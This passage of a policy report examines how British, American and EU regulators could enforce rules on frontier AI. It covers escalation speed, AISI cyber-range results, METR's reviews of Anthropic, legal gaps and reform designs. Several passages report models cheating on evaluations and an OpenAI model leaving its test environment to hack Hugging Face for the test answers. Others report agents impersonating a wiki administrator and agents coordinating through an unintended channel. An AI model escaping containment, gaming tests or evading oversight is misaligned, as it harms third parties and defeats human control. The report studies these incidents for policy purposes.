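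The Commerce Department lacked intermediate enforcement options too, at least under the law it chose. It could ask Anthropic to withdraw the models or require a licence that in practice shut them down. An order to block the Amazon technique within, say, five days might have dealt with the same problem without disrupting most users, although Anthropic's new classifier took longer than that to arrive.

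The Italian case suggests that slow enforcement can be legally risky, although Ofcom clearly believes that care now will protect its decision later. The Garante lost because it took too long. Under the Rome court's reasoning, it could have kept its authority by reaching a final decision before 15 February 2024, more than ten months after the block. The court also noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures, even if another country's authority leads the case. So a national regulator may be able to block a product in an emergency but have to leave the fine to the lead authority.

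Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected the American order to make Anthropic less cooperative. The company had spent the weeks before the launch testing its safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, and officials then gave it 90 minutes' notice. In public, Anthropic instead offered the government more access than before. But it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $900 billion, so it had strong reasons to cooperate. A company with less to lose might have gone to court or moved some of its work abroad.

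Ireland's data protection authority has had some success with methods between these extremes. In June 2024, after intensive discussions, it persuaded Meta to pause plans to train its models on Europeans' public posts. The pause lasted almost a year, and Meta resumed with clearer notices and better ways to object. Persuasion, the bottom rung of enforcement, therefore delayed a large developer's training for longer than the Commerce Department kept Fable 5 off the market. Meta presumably knew that the authority could go further, as it did in August, when it urgently applied to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. By September, X had agreed to stop permanently. The process took only about a month, even though an urgent court application gives the company a chance to answer before a judge, which Anthropic did not get. However, giving up some training data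 is much easier than withdrawing a product, and because X settled, other developers have no ruling on what the law requires.

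## Can escalation keep pace with frontier AI?

Escalation can keep pace when a developer concedes early, as X did over Grok within ten days. Regulators that had to escalate further have mostly needed six months or more, and developers now replace their best models every two or three months.

| Case | What the time covers | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and Silicon Valley Bank | Drafting an informal agreement, still unfinished when the bank failed | About 7 months |
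| European Commission and Meta | From opening the WhatsApp investigation to a binding order | 187 days |
| Ofcom and X | From opening the Grok investigation to setting aside part of it on 14 October 2026 | 275 days, with the rest still open after 324 |
| US Commerce Department and Anthropic | From the launch of Fable 5 to the export-control order | 3 days |

Only the last row measures time from the day the product appeared. The three slow regulators also gave the firm time to answer, while the Commerce Department gave it hardly any.

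### How quickly the models change

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 around the start of May 2026. OpenAI gave selected customers GPT-5.6 in late June, AISI was reporting on GPT-6 Astra by 28 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. These four flagship models came within seven months, on average a little over two months apart. Anthropic took about as long to go from Claude Mythos Preview in April to Mythos 5 on 9 June, the same day the Commission made its order against Meta.

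A new version of a model may be only slightly more capable than the last, so it helps to look at what the models could do. AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Its easier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

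AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

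These results show how skilled the models are, but not what a member of the public could do with them, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Some Windows protections were also off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions. The success rate on hard challenges also rose in the security company Irregular's own tests, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

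AISI has also tried to measure the rate of this progress. It looks at how long a human expert would need for hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models then beat that trend too. At the February rate, the tasks would become about 2.5 times as long during the Commission's 187 days and nearly 5 times as long during Ofcom's 324. At the November rate, the figures are about 1.7 and 2.5.

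The doubling times are rough estimates. AISI has found that giving models more computing power in a test changes how fast they seem to be improving, and in July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

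Developers can choose to slow down. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, after several incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. But AI now does part of the work of building AI, which creates pressure to speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business.

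### What a delay costs

Suppose a regulator finds a dangerous fault in a model and takes nine months to go from its first letter to a binding order. If the developer releases a new model every three months, each with the same fault, two successors will already be out when the regulator issues the order, and a third will come out at about the same time.

If the fault does one unit of harm each quarter, it does 3 units over the nine months. If the harm instead starts at one unit and doubles every quarter, because each successor is more capable and more people use it, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units.

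Of those 7 units, 4 come in the last three months, so a regulator that cut its procedure from nine months to six would avoid them. If harm were constant, it would avoid only 1 of 3. The faster the models improve, the more the regulator gains by speeding up its final steps. Its order also has to cover the fault itself and not only the first model, because most customers will have moved to another model by then.

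Doubling every quarter is a pessimistic assumption. If harm grew only as fast as AISI's February estimate for hacking tasks, it would rise by about 56 per cent a quarter and the total would be about 5 units. Harm could also shrink. If a developer partly repaired the fault in each release and halved the harm each time, the total would be 1.75 units, and a slow regulator would have lost little by waiting. It is hard to know which case is most realistic, because AISI measures what models can do, not how much damage people do with them. It probably depends on the fault. Developers have good reasons to fix a chatbot that insults customers, but many customers pay for models that are skilled at finding software flaws.

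Escalation depends not only on speed but also on whether the regulator can detect breaches, deals with the firm repeatedly, can tolerate the first breach, and has a maximum sanction that the firm finds credible.

### Seeing breaches

Developers hold much of the evidence about frontier AI risk. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has provided the best look at it so far. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend.

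In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to pose much risk. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is not very reassuring for a regulator, because if the risk is low due to the models' limitations, it will tend to rise as they improve, and Anthropic might not notice.

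The review was fairly limited. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

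METR got much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

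A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Automatic triggers would be hard to apply here, since even a specialist team with unusual access could not say definitively whether the models had crossed the threshold. Such triggers are easier to apply to a measure like a bank's capital ratio, which can mislead but is at least a number everyone can agree on.

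Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for determining whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught a model to do well on the tests. If she is right, giving a regulator more documents will help less than hoped, because nobody yet knows how to interpret them.

Some breaches are easier to recognise but slow to become public. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to work on tasks together, and posed as one of its administrators. This became public in September 2026, but OpenAI had apparently known for many months, according to Moody (2026) in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. The government's own testing can also stop. Agents in one AISI evaluation acted against real people outside the test, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for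 evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October.

There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could station staff at each of them. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to something similar, promising outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

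Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection is the strongest, since Anthropic could end METR's access at any time, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The social ties are a more ordinary problem, since bank supervisors get close to banks too, and METR discloses its ties.

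A law could give a public inspector the same access permanently. In the earlier safeguard example, a resolute regulator has to catch somewhat more than one breach in three to make cheating unprofitable. Resident inspectors could probably manage that for skipped tests or late incident reports. They would have much more trouble detecting a dangerous ability that the developer hasn't found.

### Repeated dealings

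Frontier AI looks much better on this condition. The same few companies release a new model every few months, and AISI has published tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI since late 2024. A developer that misled officials about one model would have to deal with them again on the next, whereas a small factory may never see the same inspector twice.

However, these dealings are mostly with AISI, which can't punish anyone. In tit-for-tat, the player who notices the cheating also retaliates, but AISI would have to pass the matter to Ofcom, the data protection regulator or a minister, and their powers might not cover the problem.

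Axelrod's formula also assumes that the stakes stay the same from round to round. In one example, the payoffs are 5 for cheating a cooperative partner, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual cheating and 0 for cooperating with a cheat. Tit-for-tat is then stable if the developer gives the next round more than two-thirds of the weight it gives this one. If being first with a new model becomes more valuable and the payoff for cheating rises to 5.5, that fraction has to be above 0.83. If the payoff rises to 6, the fraction has to exceed 1, so the developer would need to care more about the next round than the present one.

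These payoffs are invented, but companies do face the pressure they represent. Calvin's list, as Mowshowitz relays it, includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this has a principled reason, as well as a commercial one, not to let a regulator delay its next release.

A long relationship may not count for much in an emergency. Anthropic had worked with US officials for weeks before it launched Fable 5. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official nevertheless blamed the export-control order on how Anthropic had reacted to the government's concerns. Responsive regulation recommends escalating because of a firm's attitude, but it was designed for regulators who judge that attitude over many visits, not during an afternoon of telephone calls.

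### Harm that nobody can undo

Most frontier models run on their developers' computers, so a developer can switch one off for everybody at once. Less than a day after the export-control order, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic would do this to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Few industries can recall a product that quickly. A carmaker that recalls a faulty brake, for example, has to wait for drivers to bring their cars in.

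This is a good reply to the worry about speed, and it means the slow part is usually the decision. But switching a model off only prevents further harm and doesn't recover data that attackers have already stolen. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so an equally capable model with its safeguards removed could break in overnight while officials were still working out whom to call. Attackers could also run many attempts at once, at $168 each.

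A regulator also cannot count on small incidents coming before large ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market with a regulator that escalates in steps. The regulator can't see what the models can do, so it relies on public signals, incident reports and the media. Each incident, including the first, has a 7 per cent chance of being "critical", the worst of four levels. A critical incident could therefore happen before the regulator had any reason to escalate. The researchers chose the 7 per cent figure and did not set out to test escalation, so it is not an estimate of the real risk. But if severity is at all random, some firms will cause a disaster with their first offence.

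Waiting is least safe with open-weight models, which the developer can't switch off. By AISI's measurements, leading open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If a regulator took nine months to restrict a closed model, anyone might by then be able to download an open-weight model that was about as capable.

### Withdrawing a model that governments use

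Since the export-control order, developers have had good reason to believe an American threat to withdraw a model. Britain's threat is weaker because the government needs the models itself. The British government's case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how its Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring the use of frontier AI to defend public services, after models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 proved far more capable than earlier ones. If Britain ordered a developer to withdraw such a model, it could lose a tool for finding flaws in its own systems while criminals or hostile states used other models to look for the same flaws. Ministers have also said they fear losing access to American technology. A developer that hears this will think Britain less likely to go through with a ban.

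This dependence is likely to grow. A department can stop using a model fairly easily during a trial, but not after it has rebuilt its security around the model. The top sanction may therefore become less believable just as the models become more dangerous.

The threat is more credible if the government can withdraw a model from most customers and keep it available to a few. The Commerce Department did roughly this when it let selected cyber defenders return to Mythos 5 first. This was practical because Anthropic already chose Mythos 5's customers individually, which it didn't do for a public model like Fable 5.

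## Which risks does no existing regulator cover?

Britain's threat to withdraw a dangerous AI model is weak because no regulator has a general power to carry it out. Regulators also have little power over a model that its developer is still training or using only in-house. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it.

Two parliamentary committees examined these gaps in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights focused mainly on people AI already affects, such as workers flagged by software for disciplinary action without good reason. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on the most capable models. Both want developers to bear more of the responsibility.

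### Ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its list of ten gaps on 18 November. A month earlier, it had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns, and had put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its announcement *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The table groups the gaps by when they matter and adds what each means for a regulator.

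| When it matters | The gap | What a regulator can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Point to a limit that a model has crossed |
| Before release | No statutory power of access to models | Test a model that the developer won't share |
| Before release | No independent verification of safety claims | Make a developer submit its claims to an outside check |
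| Before release | Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Set conditions for a model that has no customers |
| Before release | No duty to produce evidence of safety | Delay a release because the evidence is missing |
| After release | No mandatory incident reports | Count on hearing about a serious failure |
| After release | No power to restrict or halt deployment | Order a model off the market because it is dangerous |
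| After release | Weak safeguards for irreversible releases | Get a published model back |
| After harm | Inadequate liability and redress | Make sure that victims receive compensation |
| Throughout | Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protect every employee who reports a danger |

The missing thresholds make several of the other gaps worse. An enforcement pyramid starts with an official explaining a rule, but here there is no rule to explain. A developer whose new model can break into hospital networks has not crossed any limit in British law, so a regulator would have no breach to cite in a warning letter. Developers have set their own thresholds, but they can change them.

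### Before release

The AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on voluntary cooperation, so a developer could hand over a model only a few days before launch, or hold back the version with the fewest safeguards. In effect, the burden of proof is on officials, who have to show that a model is dangerous using access that the developer controls.

Training and internal use are even harder to reach under a policy of regulating AI at the point of use, because a model used only by its developer's staff has no customers and belongs to no sector. A regulator that first sees a model on its release day would have missed both. Internal use may still matter a great deal to everyone else if staff are using the model to build the next one. According to the AISI letter that Andy Burnham read to MPs, as recorded by Byrne, it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable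 AI without human involvement.

### The 2026 test incidents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. It did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the model was its own. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing the model's hacking ability with the safeguards off, and that the model left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

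OpenAI said it had been evaluating two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the break-in mainly to an "internal-only research model".

Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had also reported incidents over the summer in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel nobody had meant them to have. Every incident arose in testing or development, so sector regulators had no bank, hospital or other customer to question.

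No British or American regulator had a specific duty to prevent a developer's model from breaking into another company during a test. Several bodies had some power to investigate afterwards:

| Body | Could it investigate? | Could it stop the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Only with the developer's agreement | No |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Yes, if the incident involved personal data and British law applied | It could restrict the use of personal data, but not hacking tests as such |
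| US Justice Department | Yes, if it suspected a crime | Only through a court |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes, for unfair or deceptive business practices | By an order, normally after an investigation |
| US Commerce Department | Yes, for breaches of export rules | It could restrict access by foreigners, but probably not tests by American staff |
| California's Attorney General | Yes, under state law | Only through a court |

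British regulators had little claim to jurisdiction over the OpenAI case, because an American company's model had broken into another American company. They had a better claim over AISI's incident, but the organisation responsible was the government's own tester. Narayan says that AISI stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published its findings. A good regulator would have required roughly the same, though AISI was investigating itself.

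In June, the US Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market because of what users might get it to do. Within weeks, OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had actually broken into a company. Export law offered no obvious way to intervene, because OpenAI had neither released the model nor sent it abroad.

Criminal law was an awkward fit too. American hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*). OpenAI's staff had set the test, but Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent". By mid-October, California's Attorney General had opened an inquiry but nobody had filed criminal charges, according to the journalist Jordan Mills (2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). Existing law may offer no clear-cut answer (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). California's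 new frontier AI law did not cover the incident either (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

It is also unclear who would have had to report the break-in if OpenAI had kept quiet. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan's statement to Parliament three days later listed new funding and guidance but no duty on developers to report. British data protection law requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal data they held within 72 hours, so the victim of an attack may have to report it while the developer that caused it says nothing.

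Narayan argued that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If so, the necessary precautions were available, but nobody had legally required the developers to take them. He also said that the organisations affected had met their own countries' cyber-security standards. Such standards mostly cover how organisations protect themselves from attack, and they did not require an AI developer to keep its model from attacking someone else.

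### Models that anyone can copy

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. If a developer publishes the weights, people can download them and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If 10,000 people downloaded a model and a regulator then persuaded 99 per cent of them to delete it, 100 people would still have copies, and any of them could share the model with everyone else.

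A regulator could still fine the developer, which might discourage the next dangerous release. It could also order websites to take the files down, which would make them harder to find. Neither measure would undo the first release. A regulator can fully prevent the harm from an open-weight model only before publication, when British regulators have the least power.

Chinese developers are releasing more and more open-weight models, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, and their low cost will probably speed up adoption. The committee also cites a warning by MI5 head Ken McCallum that rogue actors are interested in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. If such a person ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer could not monitor the requests or close the account.

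But the permanence of an open-weight release also helps people who depend on the model. MLex reports that after the American restrictions in 2026, the Commons science committee said even allies could cut Britain off from advanced models. A foreign government can't switch off a copy already running on a British hospital's computers. Willison thinks the Hugging Face incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to AI models makes software harder to secure. A regulator that stopped every powerful open-weight release would make some attacks harder, but it would also leave defenders more dependent on a few American companies.

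### Foreign developers and harms across sectors

British law can apply to a foreign company that serves people in Britain, but it is hard to enforce against one with no staff or money there. A Chinese developer that publishes a model and has no British business can ignore a fine or a demand for documents. Blocking its website would not affect copies of the model people had already downloaded.

Narayan (2026) acknowledged in October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island". Technology companies told the human rights inquiry that they would welcome more consistent rules worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. They may well mean it, since complying with one set of rules is cheaper than complying with 50. They would also benefit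 if negotiations between governments delayed national rules.

Sector regulators have a different problem when one model causes harm in several industries, because none of them has clear authority over the model. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* recounts that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority told the committee their framework gave consumers and financial stability enough protection from AI. They may be right about finance. But if criminals used a model to find a flaw in software that banks, hospitals and power companies all run, the financial regulators could only make the banks repair their systems, and health and energy regulators could only do the same in their own industries.

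The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about less dramatic harms. It called the law "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. British law also does not prohibit the AI practices that the committee most wants to ban, such as inferring people's emotions or manipulating them subliminally (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). A regulator might be able to act against a particular misuse of such a system, but not simply because the system does one of these things.

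### Liability and redress

The human rights committee's special adviser was Karen Yeung, the critic of the enforcement pyramid. In its report, published on 14 September, the committee says developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which are often less powerful and less able to spot or prevent harm.

A developer can use a contract to pass most of the liability for its model to the customer. Suppose a small recruitment firm pays a developer £20,000 a year for a model that ranks job applicants. The developer's standard terms make the firm responsible for how it uses the results and limit any compensation to one year's fees. If the model unfairly rejects disabled applicants and the firm has to pay them £500,000, the firm can recover at most £20,000 from the developer. The developer would then have little financial reason to fix the model, although it is probably the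 only company that can.

Rejected applicants may be unable to bring a discrimination claim. The committee found that people often don't know that AI has affected a decision about them, and that the reasons for its results can be unclear. An applicant would have to discover that the firm used a model, get enough information to show discrimination, and work out whether to blame the firm, the developer or both. The ICO could investigate the firm's use of personal data, but it can't award compensation, so the applicant would still have to settle or go to court.

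Small losses are especially likely to go unchallenged. If a faulty model cost 100,000 people £50 each, the total would be £5 million, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over £50. A human official making the same mistake would probably affect far fewer people before somebody noticed. The committee worried about this combination of speed and scale, and about its effect on groups that already face discrimination.

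### Whistleblowers

When outsiders haven't seen a model, employees are one of the few sources of information about it. British employment law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety. Suppose an engineer learns that her employer skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run. If no law requires the test, she may not be reporting a breach of a legal duty. She would probably have to argue that skipping it endangered someone, which is much harder to judge before anything has gone wrong.

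Many of the relevant employees work in California, where British employment law is unlikely to help them. California's frontier AI law protects whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

An employee also needs to be able to report a problem to someone with the power to act on it. The safety directors Braithwaite watched in coal mines could speak privately to inspectors, who had that power. An AI engineer could approach AISI, which would understand the problem but could not order the company to fix it.

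### Does existing law cover more than critics allow?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that examines how English law applies to new technology, is much less worried about liability. In July 2026 it published a legal statement on accidental harm caused by AI. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the taskforce concluded that English law is generally flexible enough to handle these cases through familiar doctrines such as contract and negligence. The taskforce recognised that complicated supply chains create uncertainty. But A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* explains that it thought these difficulties no greater than those courts had overcome with earlier technologies.

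To prove negligence, a claimant has to show, among other things, that a company failed to take reasonable care. If Narayan is right that well-known precautions would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, his point would help show that failure. Courts can also refuse to enforce some unreasonable limits on liability in a company's standard terms, which might help the recruitment firm if English law governs its contract.

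Several other laws could apply. Deliberately breaking into a computer is a crime whether or not the person uses a model to do it. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. But the Act defines products as goods and electricity, so it may not cover software used online.

Health and safety law may reach further. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people outside their workforce, as far as is reasonably practicable, from risks to health or safety created by their work. Inspectors can prohibit an activity that risks serious injury before anyone gets hurt. They might conceivably be able to act against a developer in London whose model could help people make biological weapons. This would be a bold use of a law written for more ordinary workplaces, and it would not help with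 stolen data or models trained abroad.

The taskforce's statement doesn't answer many of the human rights committee's concerns, because it leaves out data protection and public authorities' use of AI. The committee's examples included software that profiles prisoners and systems that scan faces in public places. Courts also develop the law one case at a time, and only if somebody sues. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to deal with the break-in, but a public interest law group sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If the group wins, developers will have a stronger reason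 to contain their models, but they may release several more before the court rules.

The consultancy Handley Gill told the human rights committee that the immediate problem was regulators' ability or willingness to enforce existing laws. That criticism is fair where a law clearly applies, as data protection law does to many uses of AI. It is less persuasive for the regulatory gaps before a model's release, because even a more willing regulator could not demand to see a model without a statutory right to do so.

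Ministers have one relevant power under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harm from illegal AI-generated content. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) reports that they had made none by mid-October. Such regulations might cover the images that people create privately with Grok, which Ofcom said it could not investigate. They would be much less suited to controlling a model that breaks into another company during a test.

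## Which reforms would close the gaps, and at what cost?

Most of the gaps come down to two missing powers: to examine a model without its developer's consent, and to stop a model that is too dangerous. The European Commission has had versions of both since August 2026, but by 6 December it had not opened a formal investigation into any developer. New powers therefore aren't enough unless someone is ready to use them. Four designs would supply these powers to very different degrees:

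| Design | Gaps it would close | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sector regulators and add a coordinating body | Few, though regulators could share what they know | Quick to set up | Nobody gains power over a model's release |
| Put duties on developers and create an office to enforce them | Access, incident reports and some outside checks; in the EU, withdrawal too | Two years from law to enforcement in the EU | Few staff in the EU, small fines in American states |
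| Create an industry body under state supervision | Testing before release, once it is compulsory | Could start at once with volunteers | Weak without a law and a public agency above it |
| Create a regulator able to pause or ban models | Most gaps before and after release | Slow to create, potentially quick to act | Companies could capture it and politicians could misuse it |

None of these designs would settle who compensates victims, which would need a separate change to liability law.

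### A coordinating body

The cheapest reform is a coordinating body, which is also the one British regulators told Parliament they could accept. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum already does part of this job. A stronger version could keep one file on each developer, so that a regulator wouldn't mistake a developer's third failure for its first. It could also choose one regulator to lead when an incident involved several.

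A coordinating body would not help when none of its members has the necessary power. After the test incidents of summer 2026, such a body could have brought the AI Security Institute and the data protection regulator together within a day, but neither could have ordered a developer to stop its hacking tests.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares this problem to "technical debt", the shortcuts in software that make every later change harder. Governments build up regulatory debt when they stretch laws written for other industries to cover a new technology. The paper is about the United States, but Ofcom's trouble with Grok is a good British example. As with software, some debt is worth taking on if it gives lawmakers time. Coordination is a sensible first step if Parliament is also writing a better law, but it is a poor substitute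 for that law.

### Duties on developers: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties directly on companies that develop general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced ones must notify the Commission, assess and reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole) and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its enforcement pyramid looks like this:

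1. Dialogue: officials discuss the developer's safety practices with it.
2. Information requests: under Article 91, the Commission demands documents by a deadline.
3. Evaluation: under Article 92, officials or independent experts test the model, with access to its source code if they need it.
4. Corrective measures: under Article 93, the Commission asks the developer to comply or to reduce a risk. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.
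5. Fines: under Article 101, these can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
6. Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model, also under Article 93.

The order is flexible, because the Commission can also fine a developer for giving false information or refusing access. But its FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls dialogue "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough.

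The most impressive part of the EU's rules is the power to evaluate models. The rules of procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let officials demand a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. Officials can also require the developer to switch off its logs so that it can't see what they are testing. METR, by contrast, has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it.

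Enforcement is weaker at the top of the pyramid. The Commission can "request" that a developer withdraw a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. If the model earned €2 billion a year in Europe, the company could make more money by refusing, at least until the Commission fined it again. Most large developers would probably obey anyway, because banks and governments would be reluctant to buy from a company that openly defied the law.

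So far the Commission has reached only the second rung. OpenAI disclosed its break-in at Hugging Face in July, and the Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. On 6 December, 126 days after the Commission's powers began, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations might open that month or slip to January.

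Legal doubt may explain some of the delay. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, according to Stanciuc. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already contested the Act's reach in October. If the exemption applies, the EU has much the same gap as Britain for models that a developer is only testing.

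The AI Office is also understaffed. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He expects the office to learn from the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X under that law within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

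Even a well-staffed office would have started enforcing the AI Act late, because the Act came into force in August 2024, two years before the enforcement powers did. For models already on sale before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Most of those models will probably be obsolete by then.

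### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have chosen a lighter version of the same design. The largest developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they will find and control catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
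| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | Attorney General |

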